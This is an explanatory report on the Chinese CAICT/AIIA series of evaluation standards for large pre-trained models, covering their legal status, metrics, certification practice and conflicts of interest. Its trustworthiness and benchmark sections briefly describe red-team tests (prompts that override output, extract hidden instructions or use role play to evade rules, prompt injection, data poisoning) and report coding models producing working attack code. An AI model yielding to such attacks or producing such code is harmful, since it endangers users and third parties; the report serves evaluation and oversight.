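# CAICT's evaluation standards for large-scale pre-trained models

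## CAICT, the AIIA and the status of the series

*Evaluation Methods for the Technology and Application of Large-scale Pre-trained Models* (大规模预训练模型技术和应用评估方法) is a multi-part Chinese standard for assessing large AI models. It came out through the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), and the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), an industry body in which CAICT has a leading role. The parts cover how a developer builds a model, what the model can do, how organisations apply it and whether users can trust it.

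Part 4 of the series, on trustworthiness, is a voluntary document from an industry alliance, as its code, AIIA/PG 0074-2022, shows. Writers often call the series an "industry standard", but Part 4 does not fit the narrow meaning of that term in Chinese law.

### Large models, and why anyone wanted to grade them in 2022

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2023) treat "large-scale pre-trained model", "foundation model" and "large model" as names for the same thing in their survey of the field, *大模型关键技术与未来发展方向*.

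Pre-training is a way of reusing what a model has learned. According to *A brief history of pre-trained models*, researchers had long transferred knowledge between tasks by training models on hand-labelled examples. In pre-training, the model first learns from a large amount of unlabelled data by predicting some of it from the rest, such as the next word of a sentence. A developer can then adapt the same expensive model to many jobs, either by training it further on a smaller dataset (fine-tuning) or by giving it a few worked examples (few-shot learning).

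The Internet Society of China's *人工智能 大规模预训练模型总体技术要求及评估方法* (2025) is a later standard on requirements and testing methods for the same class of model, and CAICT is one of its 22 drafting organisations. Under its formal definition, a large model is a deep learning model with an elaborate architecture that developers have trained on plenty of data, and it must cope with difficult tasks and show some generalisation. According to its notes, the architecture is usually a Transformer, the neural-network design behind the GPT models, and the parameter count is generally at least 100 million. The notes also state that, for a model whose training has converged, the logarithm of the parameter count *N* is proportional to the logarithm of the amount of training data *D*. This is equivalent to the power law *N* = *D*<sup>*k*</sup>, where *k* is the constant of proportionality.

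This definition is loose. The society gives no value for *k* and no threshold for "some" generalisation, and its minimum of 100 million parameters is low enough that BERT-base, a Google language model from 2018 with about 110 million, would meet it. Part 4 is three years older than this definition and may set a different boundary.

In 2021, Baidu, Huawei, Alibaba and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence all announced models with more than a hundred billion parameters. A bank or hospital choosing among such models in 2022 had to rely mostly on parameter counts and the developers' own test results. A single score was not enough to choose by, because one model does many jobs and a buyer can't judge its speech recognition from a good result in translation.

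In 2025, the Internet Society of China gave two reasons for a common standard. Models had grown so large and complex that building, deploying and managing them had become an engineering problem, and sectors differed in the performance, safety and reliability they wanted. The society was writing after ChatGPT had transformed the market, but both problems existed in 2022, so it seems fair to assume the same reasons applied then, though the AIIA may have had others.

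### CAICT, the AIIA and the ministry

CAICT is a think tank within MIIT, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a review of Chinese institutions whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes. CAICT studies a range of technology topics, has carried out third-party evaluations of AI since 2018, and manages an MIIT "key laboratory" for AI evaluation.

MIIT relies on CAICT for routine administration as well as research. The MIIT General Office invited companies and universities to compete for a set of industrial AI projects and told applicants to register and file their papers through a CAICT website (*关于开展2025年人工智能产业及赋能新型工业化创新任务揭榜挂帅工作的通知*, 2025). MIIT also proposed an AI standards committee with its secretariat at CAICT.

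The AIIA is less directly tied to the state than CAICT. Its members include private companies and academic institutions, and it is linked to MIIT through CAICT, which manages it. *Chinese AISI Counterparts* says that CAICT probably has a high degree of influence over the Chinese AI industry because it leads the alliance.

It is much less clear which body within the AIIA drafts a specification, whether the members vote on it, or who gives final approval. CAICT's staff probably have a strong influence throughout the process, but this is inferred from the management relationships between the organisations. It would be a mistake to assume that MIIT approves the documents.

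### Four kinds of standard

The 2017 revision of China's Standardization Law recognises national, industry, local, group and enterprise standards. Three of these are relevant here, and the alliance specification is in practice a fourth kind of document, though the law has no category of that name.

| Kind | Issuer | Code | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National standard | National standards authorities | GB or GB/T | GB is mandatory; GB/T is recommended | GB/T 45288.2-2025, on metrics and methods for testing large models |
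| Industry standard | A ministry, for its own sector | YD/T for MIIT's communications standards | Recommended | YD/T 6921-2026, on benchmark tests for large models |
| Group standard | A registered association | Begins T/ | Voluntary; members may agree to adopt it | T/ISC 0076-2025, from the Internet Society of China |
| Alliance specification | An industry alliance | The alliance's own, such as AIIA/PG | Voluntary; no separate status in the law | AIIA/PG 0074-2022, Part 4 of the series |

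The issuer is the quickest thing to check. The cover of *人工智能 大模型 第2部分* (2025), the national standard in the table, lists the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration as joint publishers. An industry standard goes through a ministry's planning process before publication. MIIT draws up projects in batches, and its *2025年第一批行业标准制修订计划* (2025) sets out the selection criteria, which favor standards that an industry urgently needs and basic ones that many products can share. An alliance can issue a specification that is not in any such plan.

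Speed may be part of the attraction. The AIIA numbered Part 4 of this series 0074 in 2022, and by 2024 it had reached 0141, the number of a specification on AI development platforms. If the AIIA assigns numbers in order, it assigned 67 more in about two years.

A voluntary document can become binding if a buyer writes it into a contract or a regulator cites it in a rule. Another standard can also adopt it through a normative reference, which makes the cited requirements part of that standard. The Internet Society of China adopted Part 4 this way in a standard of its own. A developer that claims to meet the society's requirements for system security must satisfy sections 6 to 9 of AIIA/PG 0074-2022. The reference is dated, so only the 2022 edition counts. The society's standard is itself voluntary, so the citation places no legal duty on anyone who has not chosen to follow it.

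### Is the series an "industry standard"?

In everyday English, an "industry standard" is either one that an industry has broadly settled on or one that an industry body wrote. The series fits the second sense because the AIIA is an industry body. However, a reader could take the phrase as a translation of 行业标准, the legal category, and wrongly conclude that a ministry issued the series. This mistake is easy to make because CAICT is part of MIIT.

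The code is the best evidence against that reading. An industry standard from MIIT's communications side would begin with YD/T, and MIIT regularly gives a series of this kind one number, with a suffix for each part. Part 9 of its evaluation methods for natural language processing products, for example, is YD/T 4394.9-2026. The code for Part 4 of the large-model series has neither the YD/T prefix nor this form of numbering. It also lacks the T/ prefix of a group standard.

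The source for the code is the Internet Society of China's standard, which contains some copying errors. For instance, its definition of "fine-tuning" repeats word for word the definition of a "large model system" from three entries earlier. An error in the code is unlikely, though, because the same code appears in the standard's reference list and in four separate requirements. The reference list also gives the title of the part, 可信要求, or "Trustworthiness requirements".

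### The other parts

The existence of a Part 4 implies that at least three other parts were planned, and the series is known to cover development, capability and application as well as trustworthiness. The codes, publication dates and drafting organisations of the other parts are unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether the series has more than four parts. The drafters of Part 4 are also unconfirmed, beyond CAICT's general role in the series.

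Part 4 is numbered 0074 and dated 2022. The first three parts may well be 0071, 0072 and 0073, but this assumes that the AIIA numbered the parts together and in order. It could have numbered them differently if it finished them at different times. A later part or a revision could also carry a later date. Without the title pages, applying the label "the 2022 standard" to any part other than Part 4 is a guess.

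Companies' claims to be co-authors need similar care. Chinese standards normally name their drafting organisations in the foreword, as the Internet Society of China did with its 22, so these claims can be checked against the foreword of the relevant part. A company that helped to draft one part may not have worked on the others.

### Has MIIT taken the series over?

An alliance specification can serve as a draft for a more official standard, so the series might since have become a YD/T standard or be in the process of becoming one. The title of the series does not appear in four MIIT lists from 2024 to 2026, but these lists allow only a partial check.

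Two of the lists cover finished standards. *120项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, a table of 120 communications standards from 2025, has a few entries on AI, including ones on training-dataset quality and optical character recognition, but no general method for evaluating large models. The 2026 table, *91项通信行业标准编号、名称及主要内容等一览表*, has many more AI entries. Besides the benchmark-testing standard YD/T 6921-2026, it includes standards for multimodal models, models that write code, and platforms for serving models to customers.

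The other two are draft plans for future work. All twelve AI projects in MIIT's *2024年第九批行业标准制修订计划* (2024) belonged to the China Electronics Standardization Institute and covered subjects such as steelmaking and machine vision. MIIT's *2025年第三批行业标准制修订计划* (2025) has 27 AI projects with communications-sector codes, and CAICT is among the drafters of every one. The project closest in subject to the series is an evaluation method for the maturity of large-model applications, which overlaps with the series' coverage of how organisations use a model. MIIT gave that project twelve months.

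These four lists are a sample of MIIT's output since 2022, so a YD/T version could be in a batch outside them. A search by title could also miss it, because MIIT's recent AI standards mostly follow a new naming pattern, with "artificial intelligence" first, then a category such as "key foundational technology", then the subject. A specification renamed this way might be unrecognizable. It is unclear whether YD/T 6921-2026 is such a case. It sets metrics and procedures for testing large models, which is close to what a part on capability would need, but MIIT's summary does not link it to the AIIA series. Its entry in the column for superseded standards is blank, but the other entries in that column are earlier communications standards, so an alliance specification might not be listed there anyway.

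A shared title hints that subjects move from the alliance to the ministry. In 2024 the AIIA had a series of specifications titled "General capability requirements for AI development platforms", which included a part on large models. MIIT's 2025 plan contains a project with the same main title on mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their internal sub-networks for any given input. The shared title does not establish whether MIIT reused any of the AIIA's text, and no MIIT project yet shares a title with the large-model series.

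## What each part evaluates

The series covers development, capability, application and trustworthiness. For a bank buying an AI customer-service assistant, these would cover, respectively, how the developer built the underlying model, how well that model performs, whether the finished assistant works for the bank's customers, and what safeguards protect them.

Part 4, on trustworthiness, is the best documented. The fullest description of the whole series is one sentence in *大模型可信赖研究报告*, a December 2023 report on trustworthy large models by CAICT and the Chinese AI company SenseTime. They wrote that CAICT had started work on the series, which covered the development, deployment and application of large models, and that Part 4 was China's first trustworthiness standard for such models. "Had started" suggests that some parts were still in progress a year after the date on Part 4.

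The indicators in the development, capability and application parts are unconfirmed. The nearest substitute is T/ISC 0076-2025, the Internet Society of China standard that cites Part 4, because it includes requirements or examples on all four subjects. An assessor might look for similar things, but the society wrote these itself except where it cites another document, and the AIIA may have chosen different indicators.

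### The development process

A development assessment examines how a developer uses data and computing power to build a model. The evidence would be training logs, data-handling procedures and software tools rather than the model's answers.

The society requires a developer to support at least one method of pre-training, such as training from scratch or continuing from an existing model. The developer must handle interrupted training, for instance by saving progress and resuming. It must also support at least one way of spreading training across many chips, at least one technique for making training more efficient, and at least one method of fine-tuning.

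These requirements are easy to meet, since a team using PyTorch, a free and widely used software framework, would already have most of these functions. At this stage, the society only recommends that developers compare a new model with established ones, diagnose its errors and check that it copes with varied data. Developers must have a way to compress a model so that it is cheaper to run, but they need not show how much accuracy the model loses. A developer could therefore meet every mandatory training requirement and still produce a poor model, so assessing the training process can't replace testing the model itself.

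For data, the society cites AIIA/PG 0141-2024, the alliance's specification on AI development platforms, and never cites the development part of the large-model series. It may have preferred the newer document, or the development part may have been unavailable or unsuitable.

### The trained model

An assessment of capability examines what the model produces when an assessor gives it a task. The society limits its own evaluation method to the model itself and excludes the rest of the system, such as the hardware and the surrounding software. It sorts the tasks by ability:

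| Ability | Examples of tasks | Main metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Classifying text, finding objects in images, recognising a speaker | Accuracy; overlap between predicted and true positions |
| Generation | Translating, summarising, writing code, making images, synthesising speech | Similarity to a reference answer; accuracy; human scores |
| Reasoning | Logic and mathematics | Accuracy |
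| Safety | Resisting attacks, treating groups consistently, keeping records | Attack success rate; factual accuracy; yes-or-no checks |
| Industry | Depends on the sector | Depends on the sector |

The national standard GB/T 45288.2, from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration, also has separate metrics for understanding and generation. The society's capability test includes safety, which is more unusual and makes capability harder to distinguish from trustworthiness. The AIIA may separate the two differently.

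Later CAICT evaluations are weak evidence of what the capability part contains, because they may follow different standards. According to SenseTime's *A First in China*, CAICT's 2025 evaluation of multimodal models, which handle more than one kind of data, followed a separate standard called *Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models*.

Translation shows how the society scores an open-ended answer. One of its metrics is BLEU, which compares a model's translation with a human reference:

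BLEU = BP × exp(Σ *w*<sub>*n*</sub> log *p*<sub>*n*</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>*n*</sub> is the proportion of *n*-word sequences in the model's translation that also occur in the reference, and *w*<sub>*n*</sub> is the weight given to sequences of that length. BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 if the translation is longer than the reference, and e<sup>1−*r*/*c*</sup> otherwise, where *r* is the length of the reference and *c* the length of the translation. If the translation has eight words and the reference has ten, BP multiplies the score by about 0.78. A related metric, ROUGE, puts more emphasis on how much of the reference the model reproduces. Both metrics reward shared wording, so a good paraphrase can score badly.

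The society therefore adds human scores for many generation tasks. Raters mark each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as relevance, completeness, usefulness and coherence, and the assessor averages the marks. An answer gets 3 for relevance if at least 60% of it fits the prompt, and 2 if it has almost nothing to do with the prompt, so there is no obvious mark for an answer that is 40% relevant. The society also doesn't set a minimum number of raters or require a check that they agree.

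### From tasks to a single score

The society illustrates its method with a model for the telecoms industry. The assessor first chooses what to evaluate, here the telecoms model, and then picks an ability and some tasks. The ability here is customer service, and the tasks are recognising what a customer wants and sorting enquiries by business area. The metric for both tasks is accuracy.

The dataset has 1,352 prompts for the first task, each with a customer's question and a list of possible intentions. The model picks the right intention 1,150 times, or 85%. It scores 93% on the second task. The assessor weights the tasks 0.6 and 0.4, based on business needs and expert judgement, so the overall score is 85 × 0.6 + 93 × 0.4 = 88.2.

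The society wants datasets that cover many subjects, include several question formats, balance easy and hard items, and have accurate labels. It suggests using public datasets where they suit the task, including GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. It does not require the assessor to check whether the model saw the test questions during training. This is a serious omission because a model that has memorised the answers to a public test can score well without the ability being tested.

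Combining scores is harder when the metrics differ. Suppose an assessor tests Model A on three tasks (all figures here are invented).

- **Text classification.** The model sorts 1,000 messages into complaints and other messages. It correctly identifies 450 complaints and 470 other messages, so its accuracy is (450 + 470) / 1,000 = 0.92.
- **Summaries.** Human raters give an average of 4.2 out of 5, which the assessor rescales to 4.2 / 5 = 0.84.
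- **Mathematics.** The model answers 70% of the problems correctly, for a score of 0.70.

With weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, the total is 0.276 + 0.252 + 0.280 = 0.808. A buyer who cares more about sorting messages might prefer weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which raise the same model's total to 0.460 + 0.252 + 0.140 = 0.852.

The weights can also decide which model wins. Model B, also invented, is worse at classification and better at mathematics:

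| Invented model | Classification | Summaries | Mathematics | Total with weights 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | Total with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.808 | 0.852 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.832 | 0.822 |

The assessor must also choose how to rescale the scores. The lowest possible human mark is 1, so dividing by 5 gives even a useless summary 0.2. To start the scale at zero, an assessor would calculate (4.2 − 1) / 4 = 0.80 instead, and Model A's first total would fall to 0.796. Error rates need another adjustment because lower is better. The society permits weighted sums of automatic and human scores but gives no general rule for putting them on a common scale. A total is hard to interpret unless the assessor also publishes the task scores, weights and rescaling method.

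### The deployed product

An assessment of application examines a model in use. The bank's assistant combines a model with the documents it searches, the instructions the bank adds to each query, an interface, and staff who take over when the assistant fails. A strong model can still give customers the wrong interest rate if the bank's documents are out of date.

It is unclear which part of the series covers deployment, the step of installing a model and making it available to users. CAICT and SenseTime listed deployment between development and application, so either part or both could cover it.

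The society recommends uses for large models in seven sectors. A hospital might use one to direct patients to the right department, and an energy company might use one to schedule shifts. But the society sets no binding ability requirements for any industry, and its telecoms example still tests the model. The 85% is the share of prepared questions for which the model chose the right intention from a list. It does not measure how many customers got their problem solved, how long they waited or how often staff had to step in. An application assessment could measure all of these, though the AIIA's choice of indicators is unconfirmed.

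Some of the society's suggested metrics would work poorly in a real deployment. For planning a mobile network, including where to put base stations and how to angle antennas, the society proposes BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. A plan with one wrong angle could score very well yet leave a district without coverage. The society's method also allows for user feedback, such as counts of likes and dislikes, which is closer to evidence about a product, although satisfied users may not notice a wrong answer.

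### The safeguards in Part 4

Part 4 covers the protections around a model. A developer with a sound training process, a capable model and a popular product may still leave customer data exposed or keep no record of which version gave a harmful answer.

The main subjects of Part 4 are clear from how the Internet Society of China cites it. The society refers developers to section 6 of the 2022 text for trustworthy infrastructure, section 7 for data, section 8 for the model, and section 9 for the service. It does not reproduce the requirements in those sections, so their wording and any thresholds are unconfirmed.

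The society also names a fifth subject, content safety, but cites no section of Part 4 for it and sets no requirement of its own there. Part 4 may have no section on content, since it dates from 2022, the year ChatGPT came out, and harmful chatbot output became a much more prominent concern afterwards. Part 4 may also cover content under the model or the service, or the society may have left out a line. In any of these cases, a developer can satisfy all four cited sections even though the society has specified no content-safety test. The AIIA could not fix this just by revising Part 4, because the society cites only the 2022 edition.

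### What CAICT meant by a trustworthy model in 2023

CAICT and SenseTime set out six aims for a trustworthy model: reliability, robustness, security, fairness, accountability and explainability. They then divided the risks by where they arise:

| Source of risk | Examples of risks | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Software framework | Security flaws, theft of model files, interrupted training | Scans for flaws, access control, encryption, isolated computing environments |
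| Data | Personal information, bias, deliberately corrupted ("poisoned") data | Checks on sources, removal of sensitive data, detection of poisoning |
| Model | Malicious prompts, sensitivity to typing errors, discrimination | Adversarial tests, further training, monitoring of users |
| Generated content | False statements, harmful material, untraceable output | Automatic filters, human review, digital watermarks |

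The framework, data and model rows correspond roughly to sections 6, 7 and 8 of Part 4. Content has its own row, whereas the society cites section 9 for the service. CAICT and SenseTime list the risks of running a service under the model, including stolen accounts and attacks on the model's API. This difference is consistent with content having become more important after 2022, but the report came out after Part 4 and can't establish what Part 4 contains.

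The two organisations described how some of these aims are tested. To test security, an assessor writes prompts meant to replace the model's intended output, extract its hidden instructions or use role play to trick it into ignoring its rules. To test robustness, the assessor adds misspellings, synonyms or irrelevant text and checks whether the answers stay consistent. To test fairness, the assessor compares the answers to prompts with and without details such as age, nationality, sex or race.

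The trust criteria in CAICT's standards also called for a model's output to agree with mainstream social values. They listed political sensitivity among the topics for adversarial testing, alongside privacy, discrimination and crime. A model could presumably answer political questions accurately and still fail this part of the evaluation.

SenseTime had a commercial interest in the subject because it sells SenseTrust, a set of tools that is the first case study in the report's appendix. Ant Group, Alibaba and Baidu also contributed to the report and appear in the appendix. The report is good evidence of how CAICT and large developers thought about trust in 2023, but weaker evidence that their safeguards worked. They did acknowledge that cropping or editing can make a watermark unreadable.

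### What a "yes" leaves unknown

The Internet Society of China's capability test has 13 safety indicators. Two produce a measurement, and the other 11 show only whether the model or its developer supports something.

The two measured indicators are attack success rate and factual accuracy. Attack success rate is the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. For example, if 14 of 200 malicious prompts succeeded, the rate would be 7%. For factual accuracy, the society suggests FActScore, which breaks a long answer into individual claims and calculates the percentage that a reliable source supports. Measurements like these let a buyer compare two models or see whether a new version has improved, if the tests are the same. The society doesn't specify a set of attacks, so a developer could get a low success rate by choosing weak ones.

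One of the yes-or-no indicators is whether a developer has a mechanism to protect fairness, such as a check for unfair output. A developer whose check catches 95 of every 100 discriminatory answers would get the same "yes" as one whose check catches five. The indicator also doesn't cover how often the check runs, which groups it protects or how many harmless answers it blocks. If an assessor turned each "yes" into a 1 and added it to a weighted score, both developers would gain the same amount.

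For some indicators, the society could have asked for a number rather than a yes or no. One such indicator is whether a model treats people consistently regardless of ethnicity, religion, sex, age and other attributes. An assessor could change only the applicant's sex in 1,000 loan questions and count how often the answer changes, which is close to the comparison that CAICT and SenseTime described in 2023. The indicator for withstanding attacks has a similar weakness, because few models resist every attack and the society does not state what share a model must resist to earn a "yes".

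A yes-or-no check makes more sense for record-keeping. An auditor can easily verify, for example, whether a developer records the version number of its model. Such checks are also useful where experts have not agreed on a metric, as with explanations of how a model reached its answer.

The society treats sections 6 to 9 of Part 4 as requirements that a developer either meets or does not. A claim of conformity is therefore a "yes" answer, even if some of the requirements involve measurements.

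## How CAICT turns standards into ratings and certificates

In its Trusted AI (可信AI) programme, CAICT tests AI products against standards it helped write. Several companies hold certificates from CAICT, but no model is confirmed to have passed any part of the large-scale pre-trained model series. Most documented results are based on other standards.

### Evaluations, ratings, certificates and certification

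An evaluation tests a product, a rating places the result on a scale, and a certificate records that the product passed or reached a level. In accredited certification, a certification body attests that a product conforms to a standard, and a separate accreditation body has checked that the certifier is competent and impartial.

CAICT offers evaluations, ratings and certificates. Companies that advertise its large-model certificates don't mention accreditation, so the certificates probably don't count as accredited certification.

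Headlines sometimes use the word "certification" (认证) for CAICT's tests, evaluations and inspections. Tianyi Cloud's *引领人工智能时代,天翼云息壤智算一体机获信通院权威认证* (2025) announces an "authoritative certification" (权威认证) for an appliance that trains and runs large models, but the text describes three CAICT tests. China.com's *华为云MaaS获信通院高质量Token服务首批认证* (2026) also has the word in its title, while the article describes an evaluation and a certificate for Huawei Cloud's model-hosting service. The speech-technology company AISpeech used the same word in *再获权威认证！思必驰成为首批通过云模芯用协同功能检验的企业* (2026) for an inspection certificate (检验证书) that CAICT and its laboratory CTTL issued jointly.

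### From registration to published result

CAICT's 2026 safety assessments show the process most clearly. According to *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, CAICT invited companies to register for tests scheduled for June and July, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The tests covered areas such as the safety of models that write code, the trustworthiness of development platforms and the security of AI smartphones.

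Other schemes probably follow a similar process. CAICT often presents results at its own events. For example, Huawei Cloud received its certificate at a CAICT seminar on 16 June 2026, and AISpeech received one at a CAICT-organised conference on 28 July. The company then publishes an announcement, which may be the only detailed account a buyer can find.

The fees and the certificates' period of validity are unconfirmed. It is also unclear whether companies see sample questions beforehand or can retake a test they fail.

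Validity matters because developers often replace their models. AISpeech's certificate covers version V28 of its platform, so a customer can check which version CAICT tested. SenseTime attributes its rating to the SenseNova Unified Large Model, launched in January 2025, but its announcement also describes the abilities of SenseNova V6, which came out in April. A customer buying V6 can't tell from the announcement whether the rating applies to it.

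### What a level or a pass requires

SenseTime's rating comes from the only documented scheme with levels, the Trusted AI evaluation of multimodal models, which CAICT launched in January 2025. SenseNova was the first model in China to receive the highest rating, Level 4+. More than 60 organisations jointly developed the standard. The evaluation has over 30 indicators across four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised testing).

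SenseTime reports strong results in areas such as converting one kind of data into another and adapting to different industries, but gives no scores. It also doesn't explain what separates 4+ from 4, or what the lower levels require. A buyer therefore can't tell how hard it was for SenseNova to reach the top of the scale.

Huawei Cloud's evaluation is more informative because some of its thresholds are public. It concerns the supply of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. To reach the baseline for general business use, a service must produce at least 55 tokens per second, deliver the first token within 0.9 seconds and complete 99.9% of calls successfully.

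At those limits, a 550-token answer would take about 0.9 + 550/55 = 10.9 seconds. If a bank's assistant made 200,000 calls a day, 200 of them could fail even though the service met the baseline. A service could also meet all three thresholds while giving wrong answers. The full evaluation has 24 indicators in six modules, including trustworthiness, maintenance and billing. The Securities Times's *华为云通过中国信通院“可信AI-Token服务质量评估”* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud met the requirements in all six. The thresholds for the other modules are unconfirmed.

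### Which results rest on the series?

An evaluation from June 2023 may be the best example of CAICT turning its standards into ratings. TechNode's *Qihoo 360's new AI product becomes first in China* (2023) reports that 360GPT-S2-V8, a model from the security-software company Qihoo 360, was the first Chinese large language model to pass CAICT's test of "basic capabilities". The ten criteria included multi-turn dialogue, coding, reasoning, translation and making images from text.

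That subject would suit the capability part of the series, and the date is plausible. But TechNode doesn't name the standard, and the evaluation's title mentions "AIGC" (AI-generated content), which might indicate a different standard. TechNode also reports a pass but gives no level. Qihoo 360 passed a separate assessment by the China Electronics Standardization Institute, according to The Decoder's *China releases first four politically approved language models*, so a claim that its model "passed the official test" could refer to either assessment.

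There is no comparable candidate for the development, application or trustworthiness parts. The other results have a different basis:

| Date | Product | Result | Standard or method |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Tianyi Cloud's Xirang appliance | Passed three tests | Separate criteria for appliances and computing systems |
| 2025 | SenseTime's SenseNova | Level 4+ | *Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models* |
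| June 2026 | Huawei Cloud's model-hosting service | Certificate | 人工智能词元（Token）服务质量能力要求, on the quality of token services |
| July 2026 | AISpeech's CUI platform, V28 | Inspection certificate | 云模芯用协同功能测试方案, on how models, chips, cloud services and applications work together |

CAICT's laboratory, CTTL, also writes its own evaluation methods. It gave a "Multi-modal LLM Capability Certificate" to Cangjie, a model from the car-sales website Autohome. CTTL had decided that general tests did not cover the needs of car buyers, so it wrote a method, FG-Z18-0007-02, that assesses general abilities, knowledge of the car trade, performance on multimodal tasks, and security and compliance. CTTL says that Cangjie performed well and met the requirements, but gives no scores.

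In *China's First Standard for Large Models in the Banking Industry Released*, Industrial Bank (CIB) describes itself as a core co-author of CAICT's 2024 banking standard, which covers uses such as customer service, fraud prevention and auditing. Co-writing the standard doesn't mean that CIB's own model has passed an evaluation against it.

CAICT may base future certificates on ministry standards. In August 2026, National Business Daily's *中国信通院牵头的大模型平台系列行业标准发布* (2026) reported that MIIT had approved a group of CAICT-led standards for large-model platforms, covering data processing, training, inference and the management of computing resources. Four took effect on 1 November. Their stated purposes include supporting evaluation and product selection, which is also the purpose of the Trusted AI programme.

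### Firms on both sides of the test

CAICT helps write the standards, runs the tests and issues the certificates, and it often works on standards with the firms whose products it rates. Buyers have reason to be cautious, because firms may shape a test to suit their own products and the public may hear only about the successes.

Several companies that CAICT has rated or certified have also worked with it. In 2023, the vice chairs of CAICT's working group on large language models came from iFlytek, Huawei, Baidu and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, according to TechNode. At the seminar where Huawei Cloud received its certificate, CAICT, Huawei Cloud and other companies began preparing an AIIA working group on token services. AISpeech joined a CAICT-led industry group in June 2026 and received its certificate in July. SenseTime wrote the 2023 report on trustworthy models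 with CAICT before receiving the top multimodal rating. It is unclear whether SenseTime was also one of the 60-odd organisations behind the multimodal standard.

None of this proves that CAICT has favoured anyone. Qihoo 360, the first to pass the 2023 test, is not among the firms that TechNode lists as supplying vice chairs. But a standard can favour its drafters without anyone cheating. CIB says it put special emphasis on "privatization deployment", which appears to mean running a model on an organisation's own systems. Banks have good reasons to want this, but requiring it would also help suppliers who already offer it. CIB's incentives are mixed, because it has its own model, ChatCIB, but also an interest in buying good products.

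Selective publicity is a problem even if every test is fair. Suppose 40 products enter an evaluation and 10 pass. If only those 10 issue press releases, readers don't learn about the 30 failures and can't tell whether the test was demanding. Huawei Cloud, Tianyi Cloud and AISpeech all advertise that they were in the "first batch" to pass, but that phrase only describes when they took the test.

One argument for the arrangement is that companies contribute technical knowledge. In June 2026, CAICT released a benchmark for AI agents that maintain large computing clusters. According to Science and Technology Daily's *中国信通院发布AI Infra运维领域首个评测基准* (2026), the company Infinigence AI supplied nearly ten billion real maintenance records, from which experts developed 103 test cases. The cases cover 44 kinds of problem and six types of chip, five of them Chinese. CAICT would have struggled to build this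 without a company that runs such clusters. But Infinigence's role also strengthens the objection to the arrangement, because if the company enters its own agent, it will have seen the data behind the questions.

Industry involvement also seems to help keep a testing programme running. In ChinAI's *Abandoned?*, a 2025 check on three Chinese safety benchmarks, Ding found that two had received no updates since December 2023 and January 2024, while CAICT's was still producing results every quarter. Ding later said that one reason was CAICT's collaboration with the AIIA, which brings in companies. CAICT's position within MIIT may matter as much, and three benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations.

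A common test also helps buyers, who would otherwise have to rely on the developers' own figures. Even an imperfect test lets them compare models, provided that CAICT publishes more than the fact that a model passed.

Letting companies help with drafting is therefore easier to justify than the present level of disclosure. CAICT could keep its industry partners and still publish what each level requires, how many products entered and what each one scored. Outsiders could then judge how much the conflict of interest mattered, though it would remain.

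### The AI Safety Benchmark

CAICT has run its AI Safety Benchmark with the AIIA since April 2024. The benchmark compares how a group of models respond to the same kinds of test, and its results show risks across the market. A rating against the series would instead establish whether one product meets the published requirements. The benchmark can't replace a trustworthiness assessment under Part 4, which also covers infrastructure and data that testers can't examine through prompts alone.

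The first edition included unusual topics such as "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". Later rounds were narrower. At the end of 2024, CAICT tested nine multimodal models and seven language models against attacks such as prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text given to a model. The May 2025 update covered only hallucination, in which a model presents false statements as fact. ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* reports that all 15 models in CAICT's results had hallucination rates above 10%.

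CAICT's most detailed recent results, published in full in November 2025, come from a separate test of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. CAICT rated one model as a "controllable" risk, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the consultancy Concordia AI, reports that people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts in the test, and that 9.5% of the outputs could cause real harm without any changes. It also reports that the models refused advanced prompt attacks less than 40% of the time.

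These results suggest that CAICT doesn't publish only good news about Chinese companies. But anyone can download an open-source model, so CAICT didn't need the developers' cooperation, and ChinAI notes that most of the reported results are anonymous. CAICT also reported a "200% surge" in harmful output from one unnamed reasoning model under attack. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether harmful output rose from, say, 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%.

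The meaning of a low-risk result also depends on what the benchmark tests. According to CAICT's own report, Chinese benchmarks concentrate on compliance with domestic laws, policies and values, while foreign ones give more weight to frontier risks and malicious intentions.

CAICT's safety benchmark is becoming harder to distinguish from its ratings because the 2026 assessments lead to certificates. The results of the June and July tests are unconfirmed. In *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, Chen (2026) reported in July that Chinese authorities had started building another benchmark to address problems such as data leaks and hallucinations. Its relationship to CAICT's benchmark is unclear.

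### Fangsheng

Fangsheng (方升), which some English texts call "FactTesting", is the AIIA's system for monitoring what models can do. It ranks models against each other, whereas ratings are based on fixed requirements. Ten models could therefore all reach Level 4+, and the top-ranked model in a weak field might still fail a requirement.

By April 2025, the AIIA had completed six rounds of testing, covering more than 200 models, according to Baidu Geek Talk's *What Do the Latest AIIA FactTesting Benchmarks Reveal*. In the first-quarter results for 2025, Baidu's Wenxin 4.5 ranked first for basic abilities and its Wenxin X1 first for reasoning. The AIIA planned to extend the tests to multimodal understanding, image and video generation, and agents that year.

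Baidu's account of its victory gives neither the scores nor the margins, so it has the same weakness as the certificate announcements. The ranking is also more than a year and a half old, so most of the models in it may have been replaced. The AIIA has also updated its system. ITBear's *方升-Code2.0发布* (2026) reported the September 2026 release of Fangsheng-Code 2.0, which tests models on real software-engineering tasks.

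## How the series relates to China's other AI standards and rules

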